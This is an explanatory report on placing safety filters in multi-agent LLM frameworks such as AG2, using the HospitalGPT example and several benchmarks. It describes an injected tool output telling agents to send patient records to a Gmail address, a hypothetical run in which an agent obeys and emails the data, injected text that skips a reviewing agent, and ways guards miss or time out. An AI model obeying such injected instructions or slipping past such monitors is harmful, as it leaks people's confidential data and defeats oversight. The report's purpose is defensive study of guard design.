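# Where safety filters can sit in multi-agent LLM systems and what they can observe

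## How messages travel between agents in a multi-agent framework

In a multi-agent large language model (LLM) system, several agents work on one task by exchanging messages. Each agent is a program that calls an LLM in a loop and can send messages and use tools, such as a database query or a function that writes a text message. Developers usually get the message handling from a framework, a library that runs several agents and carries messages between them. Popular frameworks include AG2 (formerly AutoGen), LangGraph and CrewAI. The framework's orchestration layer chooses which agent acts next and delivers the messages.

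A guard, or safety filter, is any component that inspects content or an action and can allow, change or stop it. It can be as simple as a regular expression (a text pattern) that matches phone numbers, or it can be a second LLM that answers a question about each message. In a customer-service example from AG2's *Guardrails* documentation page, a user asks for help hacking into an ex-partner's email account. A pattern containing the word "hack" matches the request, and the framework passes the conversation to an agent that is set up to decline. The guard works because the request passes through the point where the guard is installed, but much of the content in a multi-agent system takes other routes.

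### AutoGen, AG2 and Microsoft Agent Framework

The frameworks descended from AutoGen have confusing names and different code, so the distinction matters to anyone installing a guard. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original framework, which came mostly from Microsoft Research. AG2 evolved from it as a separate open-source project and lists two of the paper's authors, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, as its administrators. Microsoft kept the AutoGen name for its own code, but has put that repository in maintenance mode and directs new users to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

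AG2 has since split as well. Version 0.12.0, which AG2 (2026) released in April, began a transition to a redesigned framework. According to AG2's *Release History*, v0.14 was the last feature release of the original code, and v1.0 is the redesign, built around a new `Agent` class. The original code is now called AG2 Classic and receives only critical and security fixes. AG2 warns that Classic now installs as `autogen`, while `ag2` installs v1.0 or later.

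Every AG2 method name below belongs to Classic. The two-agent trace follows the source code in AG2's reference for the `ConversableAgent` class, the general-purpose agent from which the others inherit. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Maris*, a system for enforcing privacy policies between agents, worked on release 0.10.4 and describe the same methods for sending, model calls and tool calls. (Wang is a co-author of that paper too.)

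### Why a message is both data and instruction

An LLM does not separate instructions from data the way ordinary software separates a program from the patient record it fetches. When a `ConversableAgent` needs a reply from its model, the framework joins the agent's system message (the developer's standing instructions) to the conversation so far and sends everything as one list, in which each entry has a role label. An agent stores its own messages as "assistant" and ordinary messages from other agents as "user", which is also the label for a person's request.

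If one agent writes "now contact these two patients" and pastes their records underneath, the receiving model has to work out from the wording which part is an instruction and which is data. Prompt injection exploits this ambiguity with text in a message, document or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

The framework can also act on message text without calling a model. By default, a `ConversableAgent` treats a message that consists only of the word "TERMINATE" as the end of the conversation. If the developer has enabled code execution, the agent by default looks for code blocks in the messages it has received since its last message and runs them.

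Injected text can therefore spread from one agent to others. A tool returns it, the agent that called the tool passes the result on, and the text enters the histories of other agents, where it becomes part of the input to their later model calls. It can also reach later chats. When a developer runs several chats in sequence, AG2 adds a summary of each finished chat to the opening message of the next, and by default that summary is the last message, word for word. AG2 also clears the history between chats by default, but this does not remove text carried over in the summary.

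Agents can leak data even without an attacker. The threats Cui and colleagues list include LLM reasoning errors that lead an agent to share more than the task requires, as well as malicious users, malicious tools, and compromised agents that extract data from other agents or eavesdrop on them.

### One message between two agents

When agent A opens a chat with agent B, the method `initiate_chat` builds the first message and calls A's `send`. `send` runs any hooks for outgoing messages (points where the framework lets developers run their own functions before or after a step), writes a copy of the message into A's history, and calls B's `receive`. This call passes the message directly from one Python object to another, with no queue or server in between.

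`receive` first stores the message in a list that holds B's own history with A. If the call came with `request_reply=False`, the method then stops, and the message stays in the history without a reply. Otherwise, `receive` calls `generate_reply` and passes it the whole history with A. A guard that runs inside `generate_reply` therefore checks the message only after it has entered B's history.

`generate_reply` works through an ordered list of reply functions, each of which returns a flag called `final` and a reply. The first function to return `final=True` supplies the reply, and the remaining functions do not run. By default the list starts with `check_termination_and_human_reply`, which ends the chat on a termination message or after too many consecutive automatic replies (the default limit is 100), and which can also ask a person for input. Next come `generate_function_call_reply`, now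 deprecated, and its successor `generate_tool_calls_reply`, which execute any tool calls in the latest message. `generate_code_execution_reply` follows if the developer has enabled it. The model call, `generate_oai_reply`, comes last, so an agent that has a tool call or a block of code to execute returns the result without calling its model.

When A's model outputs a tool request, the request is A's reply, so `send` carries it to B as a message. B's `generate_tool_calls_reply` finds the request, runs the function and returns the output as B's reply. The tool request and the tool result are therefore both messages between agents. This arrangement is AutoGen's standard pairing, as Wu and colleagues describe it: an assistant agent proposes code or function calls, and a "user proxy" agent executes them.

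B sends its reply through its own `send`, A's `receive` picks it up, and the same steps run in the other direction until something ends the chat. If the developer sets `max_turns`, a loop inside `initiate_chat` drives the turns instead. Wu and colleagues present the lack of an "extra control plane", a special module that directs the flow, as an advantage. It is a drawback for someone placing guards, because a two-agent chat has no central point that every message must pass through, so a guard has to attach to the agents themselves.

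Two features of AG2 complicate the picture further.

- A developer can register new reply functions, which go to the front of the list by default, and one built-in type starts a nested chat. B then holds a whole conversation with other agents and returns only a summary to A.
- The content of a message may be a function instead of fixed text. A later message can supply new values to it, and the text of the earlier message changes accordingly. AG2's documentation compares this to sending a link and editing the page afterwards. A guard that read the earlier message when it went out has not read the new version.

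### One message in a group chat

A group chat adds a manager, which relays messages between agents and picks the next speaker. In AG2 the `GroupChatManager` is a kind of `ConversableAgent`, so it sends and receives messages with the methods already described. Its main loop, `run_chat`, adds the current message to the group's record with `GroupChat.append`. The manager then broadcasts the message to every agent except its author, selects a speaker and requests a reply from that agent. The reply becomes the current message, and the loop repeats until a termination message or the limit on rounds stops it.

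Agents in a group chat send messages only to the manager, not directly to one another. As AG2 notes, every message an agent receives therefore comes from the manager, whoever wrote it. Unlike in the two-agent chat, the orchestration layer provides a central point that all messages pass through.

The drawback is that each message is copied into the group's record and every participant's history, including the histories of agents that will never need it. When `receive` is called with `request_reply=False`, an agent stores the message without replying. An agent that has not spoken therefore still has the full transcript, and its model will receive that transcript the first time the manager selects the agent.

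In automatic mode, the manager uses an LLM to choose the next speaker based on the shared history, so the text of a message can influence the choice. AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* also lists round-robin, random and manual selection, as well as developer-supplied functions and graphs of permitted transitions. A transition graph restricts who may speak after whom, but it isn't an access control, because every message is still broadcast to all agents.

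LangGraph passes messages between agents through a state object instead of broadcasting them. The developer defines the workflow as a graph whose nodes are functions, often one per agent, and whose edges determine which node runs next. Each node reads from the state and returns an update, so how far an injected text spreads depends on how the developer has laid out the state. If all agents share a single list of messages, the exposure is much the same as in an AG2 group chat, but it can be far smaller if each agent has its own fields. Cui and colleagues implemented their policy checks on both frameworks (LangGraph in version 1.0.7), so the designs are similar enough for the same kind of guard to work in either.

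### The HospitalGPT example

AG2's *Safeguards*, a documentation page about built-in policy checks, contains a small example that is useful well beyond its original purpose. HospitalGPT is a group chat that contacts patients. A person, "admin" in the log, asks it to "contact patient with diabetes for appointment reminder", and three agents share the work:

- `planner` proposes a plan and coordinates the others.
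- `data_analyst` looks up patients with a tool called `get_patient_info`.
- `outreach_admin` writes the text messages with a tool whose name, `write_sms_malicious`, gives the game away.

The patient tool returns two invented records, each with a name, age, phone number and social security number. The SMS tool returns a friendly reminder followed by an injected instruction to extract patient data and send it to a Gmail address. All three agents run with human input switched off, so no person reviews the messages between them.

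In the log of the unprotected run, `data_analyst` posts both records to the manager. Later, `outreach_admin` posts two text messages, each with the injected sentence attached, and `planner` then ends the chat. AG2 also prints what the agents' histories contained at that point. The planner had both phone numbers and both social security numbers, none of which it needs to coordinate. `outreach_admin` had the same records and the injected sentence. Under the broadcast rule, the planner and the analyst should also have received that sentence, but the printed extract from the planner's history lists only phone and social security numbers.

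The example demonstrates exposure to an injected instruction, not a successful attack. No agent in the log obeys the injected sentence, and none could have with the printed code, which has no tool for sending email (the SMS tool only composes text). The log presumably comes from a fuller version of the program, because its records include a date of last visit that the printed function never returns.

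HospitalGPT is a good test case because two agents have different rights to the same message. `outreach_admin` is supposed to receive the patient information, and the planner is not. Deleting the records from the conversation would keep them from the planner but break the task. AG2's policy for the example masks the numbers in messages to the planner and blocks the SMS tool's output.

Following the path of a message through HospitalGPT gives nine points where a guard could stand, and a tenth that the example leaves unused:

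1. The user's request, between the admin and the manager.
2. The manager's record of a message, before the broadcast. The patient records pass here once, on their way to everyone.
3. The delivery of a message from the manager to one particular agent, such as the planner's copy of the patient records.
4. The choice of the next speaker.
5. The input to an agent's model, which consists of the system message and the history. If an outside company runs the model, the patient records leave the hospital here.
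6. The model's output, before the framework treats it as a message or as a tool call.
7. The input to a tool, for instance the medical condition that `data_analyst` passes to `get_patient_info`.
8. The output of a tool, before it becomes part of a message. The injected sentence first appears here.
9. The agent's finished reply, on its way back to the manager.
10. Shared memory, a store outside the chat that several agents read and write. HospitalGPT has none of its own, but AG2 offers "context variables" that all agents in a multi-agent chat share, and content can pass between agents through them without any call to `send`.

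A guard wrapper sits outside an agent and covers points 3 and 9. Points 5 to 8 are inside the agent's reply loop, the framework code that turns a received message into a reply, so a guard can reach them only if the deployer can hook into that code.

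## What a guard can see from each position

A guard can judge only what reaches it. In HospitalGPT, a filter on the admin's request never receives the text that the SMS tool returns, so it can't catch the injected sentence, however good it is at recognising injections. Some of the ten points along the message path give a guard far more information than others, and some give it that information too late.

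### Events and observations

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut et al., 2026), a guard framework from Oracle, describes a running system as a sequence of events. Each event has a type (such as a user input, a tool call, a tool result or a message between agents), a sender, a receiver, a payload and the context visible at that moment. For example, when `data_analyst` posts the two patient records in HospitalGPT, the event is a message between agents. The analyst is the sender, the manager is the receiver, the records are the payload, and the conversation so far is the context.

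A guard observes only the part of this sequence of events that reaches it. Some events bypass the guard, and others arrive incomplete. For example, a filter function that takes only a text string as its argument receives the payload but not the sender's identity.

Let $r$ be a complete run of the system and $O(r)$ the guard's observation of it. Suppose that for one safe run and one unsafe run

$$O(r_{\text{safe}}) = O(r_{\text{unsafe}})$$

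The guard then has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. If it lets the safe run through, it also lets the unsafe one through. A larger model, more training data or a better prompt would not help, because each changes only what the guard does with its input. A guard that decides partly at random has the same limitation, since it would stop both runs at the same rate.

In most real cases, some unsafe runs leave a trace at a given position and others don't. Suppose that 60% of unsafe runs look just like safe runs to the guard. It will stop those runs at the same rate as it stops safe runs, which is its false-alarm rate. Even if it catches all the other unsafe runs, its overall catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 40 percentage points. In general, the maximum difference is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the guard observes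 on safe and unsafe runs, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

The argument concerns only whether a guard can tell runs apart, and harm can be prevented without that ability. A guard that can't distinguish a legitimate email from a malicious one can still block all email, including the legitimate ones. A developer can also remove the email tool, which requires no detection. A guard's observation also includes whatever it has stored, so two runs that look identical one message at a time may still differ for a guard that keeps the earlier messages.

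The event that distinguishes the two runs must also reach the guard before the harmful effect occurs, and the system must wait for the guard's verdict. A monitor that reads complete logs an hour later may have the best view, but it can't stop an email that has already been sent. Kachuee and colleagues accept the same limit for guards at an agent's boundary, which can't undo side effects that have already happened inside the agent.

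The event a guard must prevent depends on the harm. A payment takes effect when the tool runs, but confidential data can leak as soon as a message is delivered. If the planner's history already contains a social security number that the planner should not have, a guard on the planner's replies can only keep the number from spreading further.

### Eight positions compared

A model gateway is a proxy that model calls pass through on their way to the provider, and a tool gateway is a proxy for tool calls. A sandbox is a restricted environment where tools or generated code run with limited access to files and the network.

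| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Can it still prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User boundary | The user's requests and the final answers | Messages between agents, tool calls, memory | It can stop a bad request or a bad answer, but nothing the agents do in between |
| Guard wrapper | Messages entering one agent and replies leaving it | Model calls, tool calls completed within the turn, nested chats | Yes for incoming text. For replies, only effects that depend on their delivery |
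| Agent-to-agent channel | Each message on one link, with its immediate sender and receiver | Steps inside either agent, and content that travels by other links | It can stop the spread to the receiver, but not what the sender has already done |
| Group-chat manager | Every message posted to the group, its author and the order of speakers | Nested chats, tool calls completed within a turn, direct memory access | Yes for delivery, if the check runs before the broadcast |
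| Memory store | Reads and writes, and which agent made them if the store identifies its callers | Ordinary messages, and what an agent does with data it has read | Yes for that read or write, but not for copies already in agents' histories |
| In-loop hook | Whatever the framework passes to that hook | Steps without a hook, and other agents' loops | Yes, if the hook runs before the step and can stop it |
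| Model gateway | The assembled prompt and the model's output, including tool requests | Tool execution, and steps that make no model call | Yes, if it checks the prompt before forwarding it and holds the output until the check finishes |
| Tool gateway or sandbox | Tool names, arguments and results. A sandbox can also see file and network access | The dialogue behind a call, and leaks in ordinary messages | Yes. It is usually the last point before an outside effect |

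Whether the deployer can use all eight positions depends on the agent. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent instrumentable when its runtime has integration points where a guard can inspect an event and stop it before the action or delivery. Instrumenting an agent requires access to its execution loop but not to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. Their examples are agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's Agent Development Kit.

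An opaque agent, typically another company's agent reached through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, exposes only its external interface. The deployer can still guard the requests and replies but can't use the in-loop position. It also can't use the two gateways unless the third party agrees to route its model and tool calls through them. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection, memory corruption and hidden tool use inside such an agent may remain undetected. Their design also requires the orchestration layer to be trustworthy and observable; otherwise, the channel and manager positions would be unreliable too.

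The in-loop row covers very different views, even within one framework. AG2's *Hooks*, a page of the AG2 Classic documentation, lists four hooks for a `ConversableAgent`:

- `process_message_before_send` receives the message, its sender and its recipient, before the message enters any history.
- `update_agent_state` receives the agent and its list of messages, and usually serves to rewrite the system message.
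- `process_last_received_message` receives only the content of the latest message, and the framework skips it if that message is a function call.
- `process_all_messages_before_reply` receives the whole list of messages, without a separate argument for the sender.

None of the four wraps tool execution. AG2 v1.0 offers middleware that can wrap the full turn, each model call, each tool execution and each request for human input. A check "inside the loop" can therefore mean quite different things in the two versions.

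### An unsafe run in the hospital

Suppose that HospitalGPT's `outreach_admin` had the email tool that the printed example lacks, and that it ran its own tools within its turn. An unsafe run could then go like this:

1. The manager delivers the patient records and asks `outreach_admin` for a reply.
2. The agent's model requests the SMS tool.
3. The tool returns the friendly reminder with the injected sentence attached.
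4. The framework passes this result to the model, which obeys the sentence and requests an email to the Gmail address with both records in the body.
5. The email tool sends the message.
6. The model writes "Reminders are ready for both patients", and the agent returns this text to the manager.

In the safe run, the model ignores the injected sentence at step 4 and writes the same final text.

Five positions can't distinguish the two runs. The wrapper, the channel guard and the manager receive the same records going in and the same harmless sentence coming out in both runs, and the user boundary receives even less. A guard on shared memory has nothing to inspect because neither run uses shared memory. The unsafe run takes a little longer because it includes an extra model call and an extra tool call, but ordinary variation in response times would probably hide the difference.

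The model gateway can see the injected sentence in the prompt at step 4 and the email request in the model's output. The tool gateway receives the sentence even earlier, in the SMS tool's output at step 3, and then receives the address and the patient records just before step 5. A sandbox that permits connections only to the SMS service could block the email without reading any text. An in-loop hook that runs before each tool execution would see the email request before it is carried out, while one that checks only the agent's final reply would see the same thing as the wrapper.

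The result changes under AG2 Classic's usual arrangement, where one agent requests a tool and another runs it, as AG2's *Generate Reply* describes. The manager and the channel guard would receive the email request before the tool runs, but they would have to read the structured field that holds tool calls, because a filter that reads only message text could miss the request. A guard on the executing agent's `process_last_received_message` hook is inside the loop but would still miss the request, because the hook never receives that field.

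What a guard observes depends on the framework as well as the guard's position on a diagram. A box labelled "wrapper" can receive a tool call in one framework but not in another.

### How often the final output looks clean

The hospital run is invented, but tests show that systems often leak data internally even when their final output is clean. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured this for confidential data in *AgentLeak*, using 1,000 scenarios they wrote in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields (median 29) and a short list of those the task requires (median 3). Any other vault field that appears on a channel counts as a leak, even if it is paraphrased.

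Each scenario ran on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. In the two-agent runs, sensitive data leaked in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of message exchanges between the agents and 46.7% of memory states. At least one of these channels leaked in 68.9% of runs.

| Model | Leak in the final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output, but a leak inside |
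|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o's agents leaked slightly more often in their messages than GPT-4o-mini's did, but GPT-4o would look much safer to someone who read only the outputs. The share of runs with an internal leak but a clean output was 62.4% in healthcare, 44.9% in finance, 34.9% in law and 24.6% in corporate work.

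The overall 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without any leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses. About 60% of the runs that leaked somewhere had a clean output, so such an audit misses more than the 41.7% suggests. Even a perfect check for leaked fields in the final output would have missed those runs.

Surprisingly, a memory guard would not have flagged any additional runs, because every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or in the output. Memory may still need a guard in larger systems. With only two agents, nearly everything has to cross the single link between them, but in a larger system one agent could write a record that another reads much later, without any message between them.

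The internal channels in this test did not include tool inputs. A smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model covered those, and in 62% to 86% of cases, agents sent outside tools sensitive data that the task did not require. System logs leaked sensitive data even more often because they recorded the models' intermediate reasoning.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested several defences on scenarios without an attacker. A filter on the final output cut output leaks from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate unchanged at 31%. A better filter in the same position would not have lowered the internal rate, because it would still act only on the final output. An instruction to respect privacy, which does reach the agents, cut output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

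A prototype that also redacts messages and memory writes cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% over 120 scenarios. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. The prototype had a list of which fields were in the vault and which of them the task required. Few real guards have such a list, and leaks are harder to recognise without one. On a labelled test set, marker and pattern matching together found only 18% of leaks, while adding an LLM judge raised this to 93%.

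The absolute rates call for some caution. The internal rate is 68.8% in the main experiment but about 31% in the defence tests. There is a similar gap between the main experiment and the comparison of frameworks, which El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute to the attacks in the main experiment. Their breakdown contradicts this, because messages leaked in 69.3% of the main experiment's runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. The choice of scenarios seems to matter more. The models are also several generations old. A "leak" means that an agent shared more than its task required, not that an outsider obtained the data.

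### What a wrapper around an agent misses

A guard wrapped around each agent can see messages that an output filter at the user boundary never receives. The wrapper still has several blind spots. The most serious is a tool call that finishes before the agent replies, because the call can affect the outside world. Such calls are common in newer frameworks. In AG2 v1.0, for example, an agent calls its tools and then returns a reply within a single turn. Microsoft's *autogen agentchat.agents*, the reference for its own AutoGen code, describes a method called `on_messages()` that returns a response with the agent's final message, and a second method, `on_messages_stream()`, that also produces the inner messages as the agent creates them. A wrapper that reads only the final message from the first method cannot see the earlier steps. A wrapper that reads the stream sees more, but it can prevent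 a tool call only if the tool waits for the guard.

Nested chats hide even more, because a wrapper around the outer agent receives only the summary of the inner conversation. Wrapping the inner agents too would help if the deployer knows they exist and can reach them. AG2 v1.0 lets an agent delegate sub-tasks with "isolated streams". The name suggests that a guard listening only to the parent's stream would not receive the sub-task's events, so a deployer should test this before relying on such a guard.

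In automatic mode, AG2 chooses the next speaker through an internal agent with its own model settings. The wrappers around the planner, the analyst and the outreach agent do not cover this internal agent. An injected sentence in the history could cause it to skip an agent that reviews the plan. Each participant's wrapper would see only ordinary messages in an unusual order, and the skipped agent would produce no reply to inspect. A guard at the manager position can check the selected speaker against a list of permitted transitions, and a model gateway can inspect the selection prompt if the internal agent's calls go through the gateway.

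A wrapper also doesn't see the final prompt that the framework assembles. Between a message's arrival and the model call, AG2's hooks can rewrite the system message, shorten the history or add text. One optional capability, Teachability, appends relevant memos from earlier conversations to the latest message. If an attacker has planted an instruction in a memo, the wrapper may pass a harmless message and the model still receives the instruction. Another capability can remove sensitive text before the call, so a wrapper might raise an alarm over text the model never receives. Only a guard placed after assembly, such as a model gateway, sees the model's actual input.

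Finally, in a group chat, a wrapper that identifies the sender by the calling object always finds the manager, not the message's author. This matters for a rule such as "only the analyst may send patient records to the outreach agent". AG2's before-send hook has the same problem, even though it receives both a sender and a recipient. The message goes from the analyst to the manager in one call and from the manager to the outreach agent in another, so neither call directly identifies both the analyst and the outreach agent. The guard can try to recover the author from a name field in the message, or it can run in the manager, where it can see which agent was just asked for a reply.

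### What a guard on tool calls misses

A guard next to the tools would have stopped the email in the hospital run, but it has the opposite problem, because it sees exactly what an agent is about to do and may not see why. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards in a setting where the reason for an action matters. The benchmark simulates a retail customer-service agent with a written policy, a database and 33 tools. A second model plays a customer who tries to talk the agent into something the policy forbids, such as issuing a refund as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. The customer does not know the policy and changes tactics when the agent resists.

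Both guards check tool calls that would change the database. Tool-Guard is a set of deterministic checks on the call's arguments, the current database and earlier tool results. It never receives the dialogue. Policy-Guard is an LLM that reads the full dialogue, the policy, earlier tool results, the proposed call and a checklist for each tool.

The retail policy can require a customer to confirm explicitly before the agent changes an order. The same call with the same arguments is then allowed if the customer has said "yes" and forbidden otherwise. If the database does not record the answer, Tool-Guard observes the same thing in both cases, but Policy-Guard can distinguish the two cases because it sees the dialogue.

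Policy-Guard's wider view helped surprisingly little. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was about 39.3% without a guard, 30.9% with Tool-Guard and 29.9% with Policy-Guard. (The paper gives the reductions as percentages, but they are percentage points.) For GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate was slightly lower with Tool-Guard (29.4%) than with Policy-Guard (30.7%).

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the dialogue, because one guard is code and the other is a model. There are also some failures that neither guard can prevent. Hashemi Rad and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent makes a forbidden call or does not reach the safe outcome. In many runs, the customer eventually gives up on the forbidden request and asks for a permitted alternative, which the agent then has to carry out. A guard that blocks calls can't make the agent do this, even if it explains the correct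 next step.

A guard model that reads the dialogue also reads the attacker's story, which could persuade it. In a separate experiment, the simulated customer completed an unrelated, legitimate task before starting the attack, and the agents' mean failure rate rose to 56.3%. That result concerns the agents, not Policy-Guard, but it shows how much earlier conversation can sway a model. Deterministic checks are not susceptible to this kind of persuasion.

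Policy-Guard also interfered more with legitimate work than Tool-Guard did. Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine safe refusals and success on related permitted tasks in a single score. Tool-Guard raised this score by 8.6 percentage points, and Policy-Guard raised it by only 2.0. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Policy-Guard lowered the score slightly.

TACT-Bench has only one agent, which talks to the customer directly. In a multi-agent system, a tool gateway is often further from the evidence. The user may have confirmed an action to one agent, which told the planner, which told the agent that now makes the call. If the gateway received that agent's history, it would have the planner's account of the confirmation, but not necessarily the user's own words.

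### What no text guard sees

Guards at all eight positions in the table can see text, structured data or actions, but not the model's activations, the internal numerical values it computes while processing a prompt. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) argue that conventional guards therefore miss useful evidence. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful content.

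The probes have 12.6 million parameters, compared with several billion for typical guard models, and ran in under a millisecond. On the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, the probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard, a text guard with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, WildGuard scored higher, at 84.4% to 82.7%. The probe's best result was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, but Khatri and colleagues used only that dataset's plain prompts, not its adversarial ones, so the result gives little information about how well the probe detects disguised attacks.

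The observation argument applies less strictly here than in the hospital run. A model's activations on a prompt follow from its weights and the prompt, so a text guard with the complete prompt and a copy of the model could in principle compute them. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reads them from the model that is about to act.

Khatri and colleagues also argue that an attack has already succeeded by the time an external filter receives the response. This is too strong for an agent whose tool calls wait for approval, because a tool gateway can still block the email even if the model acts on the injected instruction. Their study did not test agents or tool calls, and it used a single open-weight model. A deployer who can reach a model only through a provider's interface usually can't read its activations.

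## Screening messages with a wrapper around each agent

A guard wrapper cannot observe the model calls and tool calls inside an agent's turn, but it is the easiest guard to install. It requires no changes to the framework's code and works for any agent whose incoming and outgoing messages the deployer can intercept. It is usually the only guard available for another company's agent.

### The procedure

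A wrapper takes the same steps for every message:

1. Intercept the message. The wrapper has to run before AG2 Classic's `receive` stores the message, and then call the original method. It treats `send` the same way. Both methods have asynchronous versions, which need wrapping too.
2. Normalise the content. A message can be plain text, or a structure with tool-call fields, files and links. The wrapper converts all of it into a form the detector can read and strips out tricks such as invisible characters.
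3. Identify the author and the receiver. In a group chat, where the manager relays everything, the wrapper has to look up the author separately.
4. Run the detector.
5. Act on the verdict by delivering the message, changing it or replacing it.
6. Log the decision with the author, the receiver, the detector's version and a fingerprint (hash) of the message. A log of the full text would be one more copy of the confidential data.

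For HospitalGPT's `data_analyst`, the wrapper could look like this:

```
def screen(message, author, receiver, direction):
    parts = normalise(message)                   # text, tool fields, attachments
    verdict = detect(parts, author, receiver, direction)
    log(author, receiver, direction, fingerprint(message), verdict)
    if verdict.action == "mask":
        return mask(message, verdict.fields)
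    if verdict.action == "block":
        return notice(message, verdict.reason)   # same structure, new content
    return message

def guarded_receive(message, sender, **options): # before the analyst stores it
    author = find_author(message, sender)        # the sender is the manager
    checked = screen(message, author, "data_analyst", "in")
    return original_receive(checked, sender, **options)

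def guarded_send(message, receiver, **options):  # before the manager gets it
    checked = screen(message, "data_analyst", receiver, "out")
    return original_send(checked, receiver, **options)
```

When the analyst posts the two patient records, its wrapper's outgoing check can mask the social security numbers, because nobody needs them for an appointment reminder. The check has to leave the phone numbers visible because `outreach_admin` needs them. The planner shouldn't receive the phone numbers, but the manager sends the same text to everyone, so the planner's own wrapper has to mask them on arrival.

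Normalisation needs the most care. A scanned patient record is an image, so its text has to be extracted before a text filter can check it. Links are harder to check because their content is stored elsewhere and can change after the check. It is safer to fetch the content once, check it and deliver that copy. The developer also has to decide whether to let through parts that the wrapper can't read. MAS-Guard, the Oracle framework by Kachuee and colleagues, lets a developer list the formats each agent accepts, for example to block images for an agent that only needs text. However, it compares that list with the type the message declares, so a mislabelled file would presumably get through.

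The detector may also fail to answer in time. If its optional deadline expires, MAS-Guard cancels the outstanding checks, records the timeout and delivers the message. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which specifies an authorisation check for tool calls, instead denies the call when the checking service is unavailable. Delivering on a timeout keeps the system running, but it gives an attacker a reason to write messages that are slow to check. For an agent that can send email or move money, denial seems the better default.

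### Checking input, output or both

An output check stops a bad message at its source, before the manager copies it, and runs once per message. It suits content that no other agent should receive, such as the social security numbers.

In a group chat, an input check has to run once per recipient, but it can apply that recipient's rights, as with the planner and the phone numbers. It also covers messages from senders that have no wrapper, which matters if some of the agents belong to someone else. Input checks are most useful on agents with dangerous tools, where an injected instruction does the most harm.

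Running the same detector on both sides adds little, because the second check reads the same text as the first. Two checks are worthwhile when they screen for different problems. For example, the sender's wrapper could check for leaked records, while the receiver's checks for instructions that the sender isn't authorized to give.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

*guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check, lists the main families of detector. Some tools, such as Presidio, detect and redact sensitive content. Llama Guard is a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Toolkits combine several detectors. LlamaFirewall, for example, has a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

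Pattern matching is fast and predictable, takes little compute, and works well on data with a fixed format. It is weak against anything an attacker or a model can rephrase. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a security gateway for coding agents, tested attacks from malicious skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent installs. The attacks succeeded in 58.33% of runs without a defence and in 57.14% with an open-source set of pattern rules for individual tool calls. The rate was 8.62% with the ClawSentry gateway, which also uses models and reviews each package before its first use.

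A trained classifier recognises rephrased content and needs much less compute than a large model, but it may have been trained on a different kind of text. Most such classifiers learn from user prompts and chatbot answers, and *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that they become unreliable on other formats. The researchers rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations, agent traces and multi-agent traces, then trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on all five formats. Its F1 score on ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories, rose by 56.57 points, so the original model can't have scored above about 43. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. The tests on unfamiliar formats covered agent trajectories and custom policies rather than messages between agents, so a deployer would still have to check whether the gain extends to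 those messages.

An LLM used as a judge can apply a policy written in plain language. Kachuee and colleagues describe an education system where a request for one student's quiz grew into access to every student's records. The route and format were permitted, and the guard inside the agent let the request through. A judge given a description of the agent's role blocked it. Judges are slower and more expensive, and an attacker can try to persuade them. Safety training also doesn't necessarily make them better at protecting privacy. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no marked improvement from two safety-trained models over their base versions, probably because whether a fact is private depends on who is asking.

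It makes sense to run checks that need little compute first and send only the unclear cases to a model. In 300 ClawSentry runs, fixed rules handled most of the 8,310 events, and the gateway made 1,150 requests to a model, equal to 13.8% of the event count. The rules for escalation need testing, though. A common design blocks messages the classifier rates harmful with high confidence, delivers those it rates safe with high confidence, and sends the rest to a judge or a person. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard model they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one unfamiliar format. Such a model could rate a harmful message safe with high confidence, and the message would then be delivered without review.

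### One message or the conversation so far

A detector that reads one message at a time can't interpret "send it to the address I gave you earlier", and an attacker can split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages. Giving the detector the whole conversation can help with both problems, but it can also mislead the detector.

Wen and colleagues simulated an agent that receives private information and has to decide what to share with another agent that asks for it. A guard model reads the conversation and screens outgoing messages. In its reasoning, the guard often treated the fact that nothing had blocked the sensitive data when it arrived as evidence that sharing it was appropriate. The share of protected items that stayed private rose from 35.5% without a defence to only 47.0% with the guard, averaged over five guard models.

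A compromise is to give the detector only the new message, the original task and a short statement of what each agent may know. That is usually enough to interpret the message without the risk of treating earlier mistakes as permission.

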